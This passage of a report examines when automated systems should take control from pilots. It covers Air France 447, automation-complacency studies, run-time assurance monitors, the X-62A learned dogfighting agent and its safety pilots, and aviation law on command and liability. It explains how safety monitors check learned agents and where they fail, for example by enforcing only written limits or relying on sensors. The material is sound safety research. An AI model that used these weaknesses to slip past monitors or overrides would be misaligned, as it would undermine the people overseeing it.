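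An unreliable override makes a takeover harder to justify. In the earlier example, a missed takeover did 100 units of harm and an easy override reduced the harm from a false one to 1 unit, so the machine could act if there was a 1 per cent chance that the pilot needed help. If the override fails 34 per cent of the time and each failure does 100 units of harm, a false takeover does about 35 units on average, and the threshold rises to about 26 per cent. A designer who wants to use the 1 per cent threshold has to show, with ordinary crews and realistic distractions, that the override nearly always works.

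## Pilots taking control from machines: Air France 447 and the X-62A

When the revised MCAS's two sensors disagree, it does nothing and the pilot keeps flying. When an autopilot disconnects because its sensors disagree, the pilots have to take over an aircraft they were not flying. This happened on Air France flight 447 at night over the Atlantic, and the crew stalled the aircraft within about a minute.

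### Air France 447: control without information

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and the flight computers detected that the readings no longer agreed. The computers disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust and switched to alternate law, a control mode without the hard limit that normally keeps the wing from stalling.

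The final report by the BEA, published in 2012, gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; the co-pilot on the right takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the aircraft climbs on to about 38,000 feet |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns; seconds later the stall warning stops |
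| 02:14:28 | The recording ends |

The aircraft fell for more than three minutes with its nose up and its engines working. Everyone on board died. According to the BEA, the crew never identified the stall.

The autopilot had a good reason to disconnect, because it could no longer trust its airspeed. But the pilots got control without the information they needed to use it:

- The screens showed that the autopilot was off and that the aircraft had lost protections. They did not show that the airspeeds disagreed, which was the reason for both.
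- The cockpit had no display of the angle of attack, the one measurement that would have shown the stall directly.
- The computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The stall warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed rose and the warning started again.
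- The automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, without an alert.
- The two sidesticks do not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and flown on safely, so this handback was survivable. The pilots only needed to keep roughly the same pitch and thrust, and the readings were wrong for about a minute at most. But neither co-pilot had trained for this failure, or for flying by hand, at high altitude.

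A better design might have spared the pilots the surprise. An autopilot could hold the existing pitch and thrust for that minute, while the screen showed what had failed, and then hand over. This would be harder in turbulence and would require a reliable measure of the aircraft's attitude, which the A330 still had. The computers on Air France 447 were right to stop using bad data, unlike those on Qantas 72, which kept acting on it. But they handed the pilots the whole task at once.

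### Why people watch reliable machines badly

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), by John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan, describes the underlying difficulty, which it calls the "control problem": people who supervise a reliable machine tend to become complacent, rely on it too heavily, or hesitate to contradict it.

One analysis, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on automation in the 1980s, divides the problem of supervising a machine into four parts. The machine may work too fast or in too complicated a way for a person to follow. People cannot pay close attention for long to something that hardly ever changes. Their skills fade when the machine does the work, and the Air France 447 pilots' lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude is an example. They also come to trust a machine that has always been right.

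Pilots may get little experience of autopilot failure. To use invented figures, if an autopilot fails unexpectedly once in 100,000 hours, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year will meet such a failure once in 125 years on average. Most pilots would retire without seeing one, and the rest would have no reason to expect it on the flight when it happened.

A more reliable autopilot can still make flying safer, even if pilots get worse at handling its failures. Suppose an old autopilot fails 100 times per million hours and pilots mishandle 5 per cent of the failures, causing five accidents. A new one fails only ten times per million hours, but pilots are so out of practice that they mishandle 20 per cent of the failures. That causes two accidents, even though each failure is four times as dangerous as before.

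Zerilli and his colleagues accept a version of this. People stay alert when they supervise a poor machine, and a nearly perfect one rarely needs supervision. Problems arise with machines in between, which are good enough that people stop paying close attention but still fail in ways that matter. For high-stakes work, they recommend using a machine only where it is significantly better than a person, and giving people the parts of the job that people do better. They consider it much less useful to have a person only watch.

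### Alarms that people do not take in

The stall warning on Air France 447 sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. Tessier and Dehais's experiment with a ground robot suggests how that can happen. Nine of thirteen operators did not realise that the robot was heading home, although the interface gave three signs: a battery symbol turned from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked twice, and the words "Back to base" appeared. Eye-tracking showed that the nine had not looked at any of these signs.

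Tessier and Dehais argue that an ordinary alarm does not help a fixated person, because it adds information when the person is unable to turn away from the task at hand. Their second trial therefore replaced the operator's video with the message, which all eleven people apparently took in. The two groups were different people and the researchers did not assign them at random, but the difference in their results is large.

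The method would need changing for a cockpit. An operator can lose the video from a slow robot for four seconds without harm, but a pilot flying by hand in cloud needs the display he is staring at to keep the aircraft upright. A designer would have to remove something less important or put the message on top of that display.

Knowing when to use it would also be hard. The researchers published fixation scores for two operators, and both scores had already risen to the highest level during manual steering, before the battery failed. One operator noticed the conflict, but his score fell only after he had resolved it, and took about ten seconds to fall. The score could therefore show that an operator was concentrating hard, but not which of the two would miss the alarm.

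### When to hand over, and whether to

Eleven years after Air France 447, *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) tested two ways of dividing the work after a sudden fault. In one, the person takes over from the autopilot, and in the other, the autopilot keeps flying and the person adjusts it.

Both depend on "capacity for manoeuvre", which is how much further the control surfaces can move before they reach their limits. An autopilot compensating for a fault can use up this reserve without the pilot noticing, as happened on the Boeing 747 near San Francisco. A pilot who could see the reserve shrinking would know that trouble was coming before the autopilot could no longer compensate.

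#### Taking over

Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, sat at a laptop with a joystick. An autopilot kept a dot on a moving line until the simulated aircraft suddenly became slower and harder to control. A sound then signaled the person to take over. Each person did the test with three alert times, one of which the computer set by detecting an unusual change in the reserve.

| When the alert sounded | Average tracking error | Roughness of the transfer |
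|---|---|---|
| Never; the autopilot flew alone | 478 | Not given |
| 5.5 seconds after the fault | 383 | 216 |
| At the moment of the fault | 354 | 82 |
| 1.1 seconds after, based on the reserve | 348 | 26 |

Lower numbers are better. People did better than this autopilot, which had fixed settings and could not adapt to the fault. The difference between 354 and 348 is well within the margin of error, so the experiment does not show that the reserve is a better trigger for tracking than an immediate alert.

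The smoother transfer, the more impressive-looking result, rests on a flawed measure. It compares tracking error in the ten seconds before the fault with tracking error in the ten seconds after. People who were alerted latest took control an average of 6.6 seconds after the fault, so for most of the second period the measured error was the failing autopilot's.

The flaw is clearer in a second test, which had a milder fault and only three participants. Those with the latest alert took over after 11.1 seconds, when the measurement had already ended. Their "transfer" score therefore didn't include the takeover, yet at 196 it was slightly better than the 209 and 203 for the two earlier alerts (lower is better).

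The participants reacted to the sound in about one second. They had been waiting for it with a hand on the joystick and nothing else to do. The co-pilots of Air France 447 also took the controls within seconds, but they struggled to understand what had happened. The experiment did not test this kind of understanding, because the participants already knew that the sound meant "take over" and that moving the stick would help.

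#### Supervising

Ten of the same people then supervised an adaptive autopilot on a more realistic model of an F-16. The effectiveness of the control surfaces fell to 20 per cent of normal, and later to 15 per cent. After each fault, the person used a lever to choose a number from 1 to 20. A higher number made the autopilot keep more of its control movement in reserve and follow its commanded path less closely.

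The human-supervised autopilot had a reserve score of 1.16, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone, and it followed the path better. This arrangement is close to the delegation that Pritchett favours, since the person sets the terms and the machine flies the aircraft.

It is less clear that the person was necessary. The participants had learned good settings for each fault in training, and a coloured line on the screen showed the fault's severity. A computer could look up the same settings. One of the rival autopilots used a fixed value of 50, far outside the range that people could choose, so a better fixed value might have narrowed the gap. In the best-performing version, the computer also supplied the damage estimate that was supposed to represent the pilot's own awareness.

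Eraslan and colleagues did not compare pilots taking over with pilots supervising, and they call their results a first step. The more useful finding for designers may be that an autopilot can report its remaining capacity before it fails. Such a report would not have helped on Air France 447, where the autopilot was far from its limits until it lost its airspeed readings.

### A crew with no pilot

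The human member of the crew may not be a pilot. For *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put people aged 19 to 35 in a simulated aircraft cabin at Georgia Tech and asked them to identify ships along a coast while an automated pilot flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it entered a zone around them.

The automated pilot had two modes. In the first, it followed a search pattern, and the person had full authority over navigation and had to steer it around the danger zones by clicking on a map. In the second, the person could still choose where to go, but the software changed the path to avoid the zones. Each participant tried both modes with few ships and with many.

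With few ships, there was hardly any damage with or without the avoidance software. With many ships, the software reduced the damage, although missions took longer. It also made the results more consistent. On a combined score from 0 to 1 for damage and time, the middle half of participants spanned 0.163 points without the software and 0.057 with it.

In a few flights, however, the software could not find a safe path between several moving ships. It flew on into a danger zone without warning the participant, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and steered away. This is a small example of the control problem, and the designers could have reduced it by making the software sound an alarm when it detected that it had no solution.

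Agbeyibor and colleagues also report that people understood less of the situation when the software was avoiding ships for them. With many ships, 44.4 per cent passed a question about the scene in this mode, compared with 70.3 per cent in the first mode. These percentages fit 12 and 19 people out of 27. A companion paper by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues gives 27 as the number of participants, although the researchers had recruited 28.

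The result is weaker than it looks because participants answered different questions in the two modes. In the first, they had to say how many red ships had appeared, and an answer off by one still passed. In the second, they had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area. One question may have been harder than the other. Eye-tracking showed no difference between the modes in how long participants looked at the control station, which at least rules out the simplest explanation, that they stopped watching the screen.

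Participants who saw the software fail said afterwards that they trusted it less. After taking damage, most sensibly concluded that in real life they would let it fly in open areas but not close to enemy ships.

### How run-time assurance works

The avoidance software at Georgia Tech is one kind of run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general idea. The main controller may be a person, a neural network or anything else. A simpler program checks each of its commands and replaces any that would lead to danger. Auto-GCAS works this way, with a human pilot as the main controller.

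A state is safe only if some available action will keep the aircraft within its limits from then on, so the program has to check more than whether the aircraft is breaking a limit now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

A basic version repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
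2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be a moment later if it followed that command.
3. From that point, it simulates a backup manoeuvre that engineers have already checked.
4. If the backup would keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it to a condition it can hold, such as circling at a safe height, the command goes through.
5. If not, the backup controller takes over while it still can.

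Take a learned agent that must stay above a certain altitude. If the aircraft is descending at speed v and the backup can slow the descent at a rate a, it needs this much height to stop:

height needed = v² / 2a

An aircraft descending at 400 feet per second needs 1,250 feet to level off if its backup slows the descent by 64 feet per second every second (about 2 g). Suppose it is 1,280 feet above the floor and the monitor checks ten times a second. If the backup waited for the next check, only 1,240 feet would be left, so it takes over now and levels the aircraft off about 30 feet above the floor.

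This calculation does not depend on the agent's intentions or training. That is its main advantage, because nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will always behave well, but engineers can check a short program and one recovery manoeuvre. They also do not have to repeat the whole check each time somebody retrains the agent.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the aircraft. If ice or damage lets the backup slow the descent by only 50 feet per second every second, the aircraft needs 1,600 feet and the takeover comes too late. The monitor also needs working sensors, so a failure like the one on Air France 447 could disable it along with the autopilot. The monitor enforces only the limits that somebody has written down, so an agent could stay within them and still attack the wrong aircraft.

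Limits can also conflict, as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may therefore cross the boundary to avoid the ground. A single program that considers both limits might find a path that satisfies them, but it takes more work to build and check.

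#### Giving control back

Designers must also decide when the backup should return control. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the agent may repeat the same command, and control can switch rapidly between them. A "latched" system keeps control until it meets a separate condition. Auto-GCAS holds its recovery until the path ahead is clear, and other systems wait for a person to reset them.

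The right timing depends on who is flying. To set the timing for Auto-GCAS, engineers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The engineers concluded that pilots would not find a takeover a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

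A learned agent will not switch off its monitor out of annoyance, so engineers can give it a larger margin than they would give a person. The larger margin may make the agent fly less well, which matters if it has to win a dogfight.

### The X-62A: a learned agent with people aboard

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft. It became the main test aircraft for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that used dogfighting to study how far pilots can trust automation. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), the programme began with a simulated tournament between agents from eight companies and later put an agent on the X-62A to fly against simulated opponents.

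The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to favour those that score well. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one team trained a new type of neural network and had it flying the real aircraft within six months.

DARPA announced in April 2024 that the X-62A had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with dogfights against an F-16 flown by a person. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the agent off, but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which side won.

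#### Who could take control

The safety pilots could take control from the agent but not vice versa, so authority ran one way, as with an ordinary autopilot.

The aircraft's experimental system also disconnects automatically if the aircraft exceeds certain limits, which returns the normal F-16 controls to the safety pilot. This handback is involuntary, like the one on Air France 447, but the safety pilot is expecting it, has trained for it, and has no other job at that moment.

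*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a related test, describes other restrictions that engineers impose. A neural network was to fly one aircraft in formation with another, but a person would fly it into and out of the test area. The test would take place only in clear weather and between fixed altitudes, high enough to rule out hitting the ground. Run-time assurance would keep the two aircraft apart, and if anything unexpected happened, the pilots of both would take control and end the test.

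These layers are necessary because a safety pilot can be too slow. Two fighters 2,000 feet apart and closing at 1,200 miles per hour meet in just over a second. The participants in the joystick experiment took about that long to respond to a sound they were waiting for. A safety pilot can stop an agent that is behaving strangely, but has little chance of preventing a collision that is only a second away.

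#### Limits that work on people too

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested run-time assurance on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. With suitable settings, the run-time assurance kept the aircraft away from other traffic and inside a permitted area.

The real aircraft flew with a related system called Guardrails in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports fourteen tests over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and, in some tests, deliberately tried to exceed the limits on g-force, altitude and position. Guardrails kept the aircraft within those limits every time.

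Most run-time assurance switches abruptly from one controller to the other. Guardrails mixes their commands, using a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the aircraft approaches a limit. At 0 the pilot's command goes through unchanged, and at 1 the backup has complete control, so the pilot feels a hard limit that comes on gradually. With a simple weighted average and a value of 0.25, the aircraft would pull 5.5 g if the pilot asked for 7 g and the backup asked for 1 g.

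Fourteen successes are a good start, but they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. They also do not show how well Guardrails would work with a learned agent in flight. Guardrails does the same calculation whoever gives the command, but an agent trained to win may spend far more time at the edge of the limits than a person does, which would give small errors in the model more chances to matter.

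#### What the flights showed

The X-62A flights showed that agents trained in simulation can fly a real fighter at close quarters, with people ready to stop them. Nobody needed the switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging, but this does not show that an agent can be trusted without those people. DARPA has not published enough data to estimate how often an agent would need stopping over thousands of hours.

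The conditions were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* points out that the X-62A does not use real-world sensors for this work or face uncooperative opponents. The paper adds that testing on the X-62A is too slow and expensive for the more than one thousand uncrewed combat aircraft the Air Force plans. Those aircraft will have no safety pilot aboard, so their safety will depend more on automatic limits.

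Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence software company Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur agent three times on a Gripen E, a fighter already in production, with a pilot aboard. According to Saab, the agent manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D.

The pilot kept the decision to fire, while the agent controlled the aircraft's path. He has more time to take back control in long-range combat than in a dogfight, because the nearest aircraft may be minutes away. But he would have to judge a plan rather than an obvious danger, and a manoeuvre that looks wrong to him may be a mistake or a good move he has not thought of.

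## What the law says about command, certification and liability

On a civil flight the law puts a person in charge, however much of the flying a machine does. In the United States, § 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain why in writing if the FAA asks.

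The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, has a similar rule in Annex 2 to its founding treaty. The rule, as quoted in imibo's *Pilot in command (PIC)*, holds the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain who has engaged the autopilot is still responsible.

A further American rule for airline captains, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), is worded more strongly. It gives the captain full authority "without limitation, over other crewmembers". The rule ranks the captain above people but does not mention equipment, presumably because nobody saw a need to rank it.

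### Who is in command when the only pilot is unconscious

Neither § 91.3 nor the Annex 2 rule covers what happens when the pilot in command passes out. Other rules cover this for crews of two or more. The American definition of a pilot in command allows an operator to designate one before or during the flight, and ICAO's standards for airlines require the operations manual to set out the succession of command. If the captain of the A321 over Spain had collapsed instead of his first officer, the first officer would have taken his place.

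Succession passes command from one qualified person to another, so it cannot work on an aircraft like N611VG, with one pilot and three passengers. A passenger who presses the Autoland button does not become pilot in command, because the US definition requires the right pilot ratings. The computer does not become pilot in command either, because it is not a "person" under US aviation rules. Those rules do count the company that built it as a person, but the company holds no pilot's licence.

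Section 91.3 is probably best read as leaving an unconscious pilot in command, though he can't use his authority, because nothing in it removes him. This reading fits the idea of a standing order, which he gave by choosing to fly an aircraft with a system that can take control, although the result seems absurd. The reading appears untested in court.

The right to break the flight rules in an emergency belongs to the pilot in command. This leaves a small gap in the law, because Autoland may turn towards an airport and land without a clearance while he is unconscious. A regulator is unlikely to punish him for that, but it would matter more who made the decision if the aircraft injured somebody on the way down and the case went to court.

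### How regulators approve a machine that takes control

Regulators have approved takeover systems without answering this question, because they certify equipment under separate rules. Those rules cover what the equipment does, how it can fail and whether the crew can stop it.

For airliners, § 25.1329 requires that each pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly, and that the autopilot not create a hazard when a pilot overpowers it. Boeing's patented autopilot that nobody on board can disconnect would conflict with this rule. Its manufacturer would need an exemption, or would have to convince the FAA that the design was equally safe by other means.

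When existing rules do not cover a new design, the FAA writes extra requirements called special conditions. It has done this for the hard limits on fly-by-wire aircraft, including the Airbus A350. A special condition for one aircraft model can therefore give a machine authority to block a pilot's command without changing the general rule that the pilot is the final authority.

The other main rule, § 25.1309, ties the permitted frequency of a failure to the harm it would do. FAA guidance gives these approximate limits for each flight hour:

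| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

A catastrophic failure also must not result from a single fault, however unlikely.

The rule treats missed and false takeovers very differently. At the British rate of 0.28 incapacitations per million hours for one pilot, a landing system that fails in one emergency out of 100 would fail a pilot who needed it 2.8 times per billion hours. Without any system, the figure would be 280. Even a fairly unreliable system is a large improvement, because it is so rarely needed.

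A false takeover can happen on any flight. If r is the chance of one in each hour, and f is the chance that the pilot then fails to override it and the aircraft crashes, the design must satisfy:

r × f ≤ 1 in 1 billion

If the override fails one time in 1,000, the machine is allowed to take control wrongly about once in a million hours. If it fails 34 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of a pilot who has to pass four tests, the machine is allowed to do so only about once in 340 million hours. A reliable override therefore makes a takeover system far easier to certify, provided the manufacturer's estimate of f is right. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong for all three crews who encountered a faulty MCAS.

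#### Emergency landing systems

Light aircraft have a comparable rule, § 23.2510, but the acceptable probabilities depend on the type of aircraft. For the smallest single-engine piston aircraft, the FAA has accepted in its guidance a rate of about one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. It reasons that pilot error causes far more crashes of these aircraft than equipment failure does, so a standard that made safety equipment unaffordable would lead to more deaths.

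The FAA approves Autoland as part of a particular aircraft model. A retrofit such as the one in the Colorado King Air needs a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing design. The approval covers emergencies only, so a healthy pilot may not use Autoland for convenience.

That restriction changes the standard the machine has to meet. An airliner's automatic landing system has to match good pilots in fog, flight after flight, on suitably equipped runways. Garmin's Autoland replaces a pilot who cannot land at all, so it would be unreasonable to keep it out of aircraft because it might not match a healthy pilot. It is very reasonable, though, to demand that it almost never interfere with a healthy pilot. Manufacturers usually keep their safety assessments confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well Garmin's system met either test.

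None of this applied to Auto-GCAS, because the US Air Force certifies its own aircraft.

### Überlingen and a written rule of precedence

Civil aviation has one clear rule about whether to follow a person or a machine when their instructions conflict. It came out of the July 2002 collision between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 near Überlingen, in southern Germany, which killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

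Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report. About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued an advisory to climb. The controller could not see the advisory and repeated his instruction after another seven seconds, and the crew kept descending.

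According to the BFU, the rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Russian aircraft's operations manual put controllers' instructions above TCAS. The people who wrote the rules had not settled which took precedence, so the crew had to decide this themselves, at night.

ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003. They now require a pilot who receives a TCAS command to:

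- follow it immediately, unless that would endanger the aircraft
- follow it even if a controller has given a conflicting instruction
- never manoeuvre in the opposite direction

The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. While the aircraft is following TCAS instead of its clearance, the controller is not responsible for separating it from the other traffic involved.

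European law also requires pilots to follow a TCAS command. In the United States, § 91.123 permits a pilot to deviate from a clearance in response to TCAS but does not require it, although the FAA tells pilots in its guidance to comply.

The machine's advice therefore takes precedence over the controller's instructions, and the pilot may overrule both if obeying would be dangerous. Annex 2 also keeps the pilot responsible. As quoted in The Wise Pilot's *Pilot-In-Command Responsibilities*, it provides that nothing relieves her of the duty to act, which includes making the manoeuvres that the equipment advises.

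This rule suits the problem unusually well. The two computers coordinate their instructions before issuing them, so the worst outcome comes from one crew obeying and the other not. The crews have only seconds to act, and the only choice is between going up and going down. Hardly any of this applies to a decision to divert, which may be why no similar rule exists for it.

The rule also assumes that someone is able to obey it. Airbus has an autopilot mode that follows TCAS commands automatically, and a pilot can disconnect it. But Autoland does not respond to TCAS commands, according to the British safety notice. When Autoland lands an aircraft because the pilot is unconscious, the duty to follow TCAS still falls on the pilot, so no one carries it out. Regulators could fix this by requiring a machine that takes control to take on the duties that come with it.

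### Europe's levels of AI authority

Most of the systems described so far follow rules that engineers wrote line by line. A machine-learning program instead works out its behaviour from examples, and regulators can't check it against a complete list of requirements. EASA has built its guidance for such systems around how much authority the human keeps.

A paper for Asian and Pacific regulators by EASA (2026) lists levels 0 to 3, and EASA's concept paper of March 2024 divides the upper three:

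| Level | What the AI may do | What the human keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collect and analyse information in the background | Every decision |
| 1A and 1B | Provide information, or help the user choose an action | Every decision and action |
| 2A and 2B | Choose and carry out actions | Full oversight, an override at any time, and accountability |
| 3A | Make and carry out decisions with full authority | Remote monitoring and the ability to step in |
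| 3B | The same, unsupervised | No part in the operation |

At Level 2 the user remains accountable for the operation, as she is today. The 2024 paper did not extend that to Level 3. It noted that giving a machine full authority would require reconsidering who is accountable, and left the question for later guidance.

The scale classifies a system by its design, but a takeover system's real authority depends on the pilot's condition. An Autoland built with machine learning would fit Level 2 while an able pilot is watching and can cancel it at any moment. If the pilot faints, the system does exactly the same things but nobody can override it, which looks like Level 3. A regulator would be safest assessing it at the higher level, because people depend on it when the pilot is incapacitated.

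Under its 2024 paper, EASA would also at first refuse machine learning in components that must meet its two strictest assurance levels, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. A learned system could therefore not be the only thing keeping an airliner from crashing. The limit is stricter still for unsupervised learning, in which the program finds patterns in unlabelled data. The paper did not yet cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train the X-62A's dogfighting agents.

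These are not idle categories. EASA says that it already applies the guidance to certification projects through special conditions.

#### The 2025 proposal and what has followed

On 10 November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA says it aims to support AI in the areas of aviation named in the EU's AI Act, and to build a framework that could later extend to other areas.

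Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's responses were still pending in September and that a second proposal, with requirements for particular areas of aviation, was to follow. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions.

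EASA (2026) has begun to address Level 3. In June it released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and covers operations in which the human is remote or absent, and it took comments until 12 August. An unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes two forms of oversight in the draft, one in which a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert and one in which a separate system replaces the human monitor.

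The second idea is close to run-time assurance, in which a simple program checks a complicated one. It may well be the safer choice when there are only seconds to act. But it replaces human oversight rather than being a form of it, because it does not make anyone available to take control.

The same summary describes a proposed credit for systems that make flying safer overall. A manufacturer could build such a system to an assurance standard one level lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. The credit would suit a system like Autoland, whose benefits count for little under the ordinary rules. It would also require an estimate of how many lives the system would save, made before there was any record of its use.

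#### How far the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" AI include human oversight. Article 14 calls for a person to be able to override or stop such a system. If it applied directly to aircraft, it would clearly be hard to reconcile with a machine that locks out a malicious pilot.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act relies on civil aviation's own legislation to adopt its requirements, as it does for cars and trains. Article 108 requires the authorities to take these requirements into account when they write certain aviation rules, which is why EASA is drafting its own version. In its original form, the article refers to the rules on aircraft design, air traffic services and drones, but not to those on pilots and flight operations, which deal with command. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not apply to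 the Centaur agent that flew the Gripen.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. High-risk AI that serves as a safety component in products now has until 2 August 2028 to comply, but for aircraft it matters more when EASA's rules take effect. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* points out that the amending regulation also changed the EU's civil aviation law.

#### The American approach

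The FAA has no equivalent scale of authority. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favors introducing AI step by step within the existing certification system, starting with less critical uses. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in flight. It also advises treating AI as a tool rather than personifying it.

Treating AI as a tool fits § 91.3, since a tool can't be in command, but it doesn't help when the tool is working and its user is unconscious. Under EASA's scale, a manufacturer must at least state how much authority the machine has and what remains for the human.

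In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight that would not require a traditional pilot. Software would do most of the flying, and a company would appoint an operations supervisor to be responsible for safety. A similar arrangement could work for an aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. The rules could name, before take-off, a company or ground operator that becomes responsible when the machine takes control.

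### Who pays when a false takeover injures passengers

Suppose an airliner is flying from Madrid to New York with a monitor that can take control from an incapacitated pilot. Over the Atlantic, the monitor wrongly registers that the captain has collapsed and pitches the nose down to begin a descent. The captain overrides it after six seconds, but by then passengers not wearing seat belts have hit the ceiling, as happened on Qantas Flight 72. American manufacturers made both the aircraft and the monitor, and the airline received the aircraft in 2027.

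#### The airline

Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, passengers claiming against the airline have to show that an accident on board caused death or bodily injury. In a case under an older treaty with the same wording, the US Supreme Court defined an accident as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. A sudden, mistaken dive clearly qualifies, so the passengers don't have to prove why the monitor failed.

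Since 28 December 2024, the convention has made an airline liable for the first 151,880 special drawing rights (SDR, an International Monetary Fund unit) of each passenger's losses, a little over $200,000, even if the airline did nothing wrong. For losses above that amount, the airline is not liable if it proves that neither it nor its "servants or agents" were negligent, or that the fault was entirely somebody else's.

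A passenger with losses of 500,000 SDR would therefore receive 151,880 from the airline almost automatically. The other 348,120 would depend on what the airline could prove. The airline would argue that it bought a certified system, maintained it and trained its crews. The passenger's lawyers would look for earlier false alarms that the airline had ignored, or a software update it had delayed.

They might also argue that the monitor or its manufacturer was the airline's agent. A court would probably reject this argument for the monitor itself, since the convention seems to mean people and companies by "agent". The argument would be stronger if the manufacturer's staff were supervising the monitor from the ground during the flight. Neither version appears to have been tested in court.

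The airline can ask the court to reduce the award if the passenger was negligent, for example by ignoring a lit seat-belt sign. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed claims for serious psychological injury without physical injury, but American courts generally have not. The convention excludes punitive damages.

If one airline sold the ticket and another operated the flight, the passenger can claim against either. But the operator is in the weaker position in practice, because it trained the crew and decided how to use the monitor.

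#### The manufacturer in an American court

The Montreal Convention does not protect manufacturers, so the passengers could also sue the monitor's maker. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Broadly, a product can be defective because the maker built it wrongly, designed it badly or gave inadequate instructions or warnings. In many states, a passenger who claims the design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

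An alternative is easy to find here, since the monitor could have prompted the captain a second time before acting or lowered the nose more gently. The maker would reply that a slower response would miss some pilots who really had collapsed.

That defence is reasonable, but it could sound terrible to a jury. A designer who used the 1 per cent takeover threshold from the earlier example would have a document showing that she expected up to 99 of every 100 takeovers to be false. She would have to explain that a false takeover was supposed to be only a brief nuisance, in a case where one had injured passengers. Courts have not yet ruled on whether a deliberately high rate of false takeovers is acceptable because it saves more people overall.

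FAA certification would help the maker but would not give it immunity. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that federal aviation law does not generally displace state-law claims about aircraft design. State law still gives way if a manufacturer could not obey both state and federal law.

The closest past cases did not settle the main questions. Spanish courts, applying American product law, held two makers of TCAS equipment liable to families of Überlingen victims, in a case that reached Spain's Supreme Court in 2015. TCAS only advises pilots, so the case did not involve a machine taking control. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families. This spared them a long dispute over fault, but as a result no jury had to divide the blame between MCAS and the crew.

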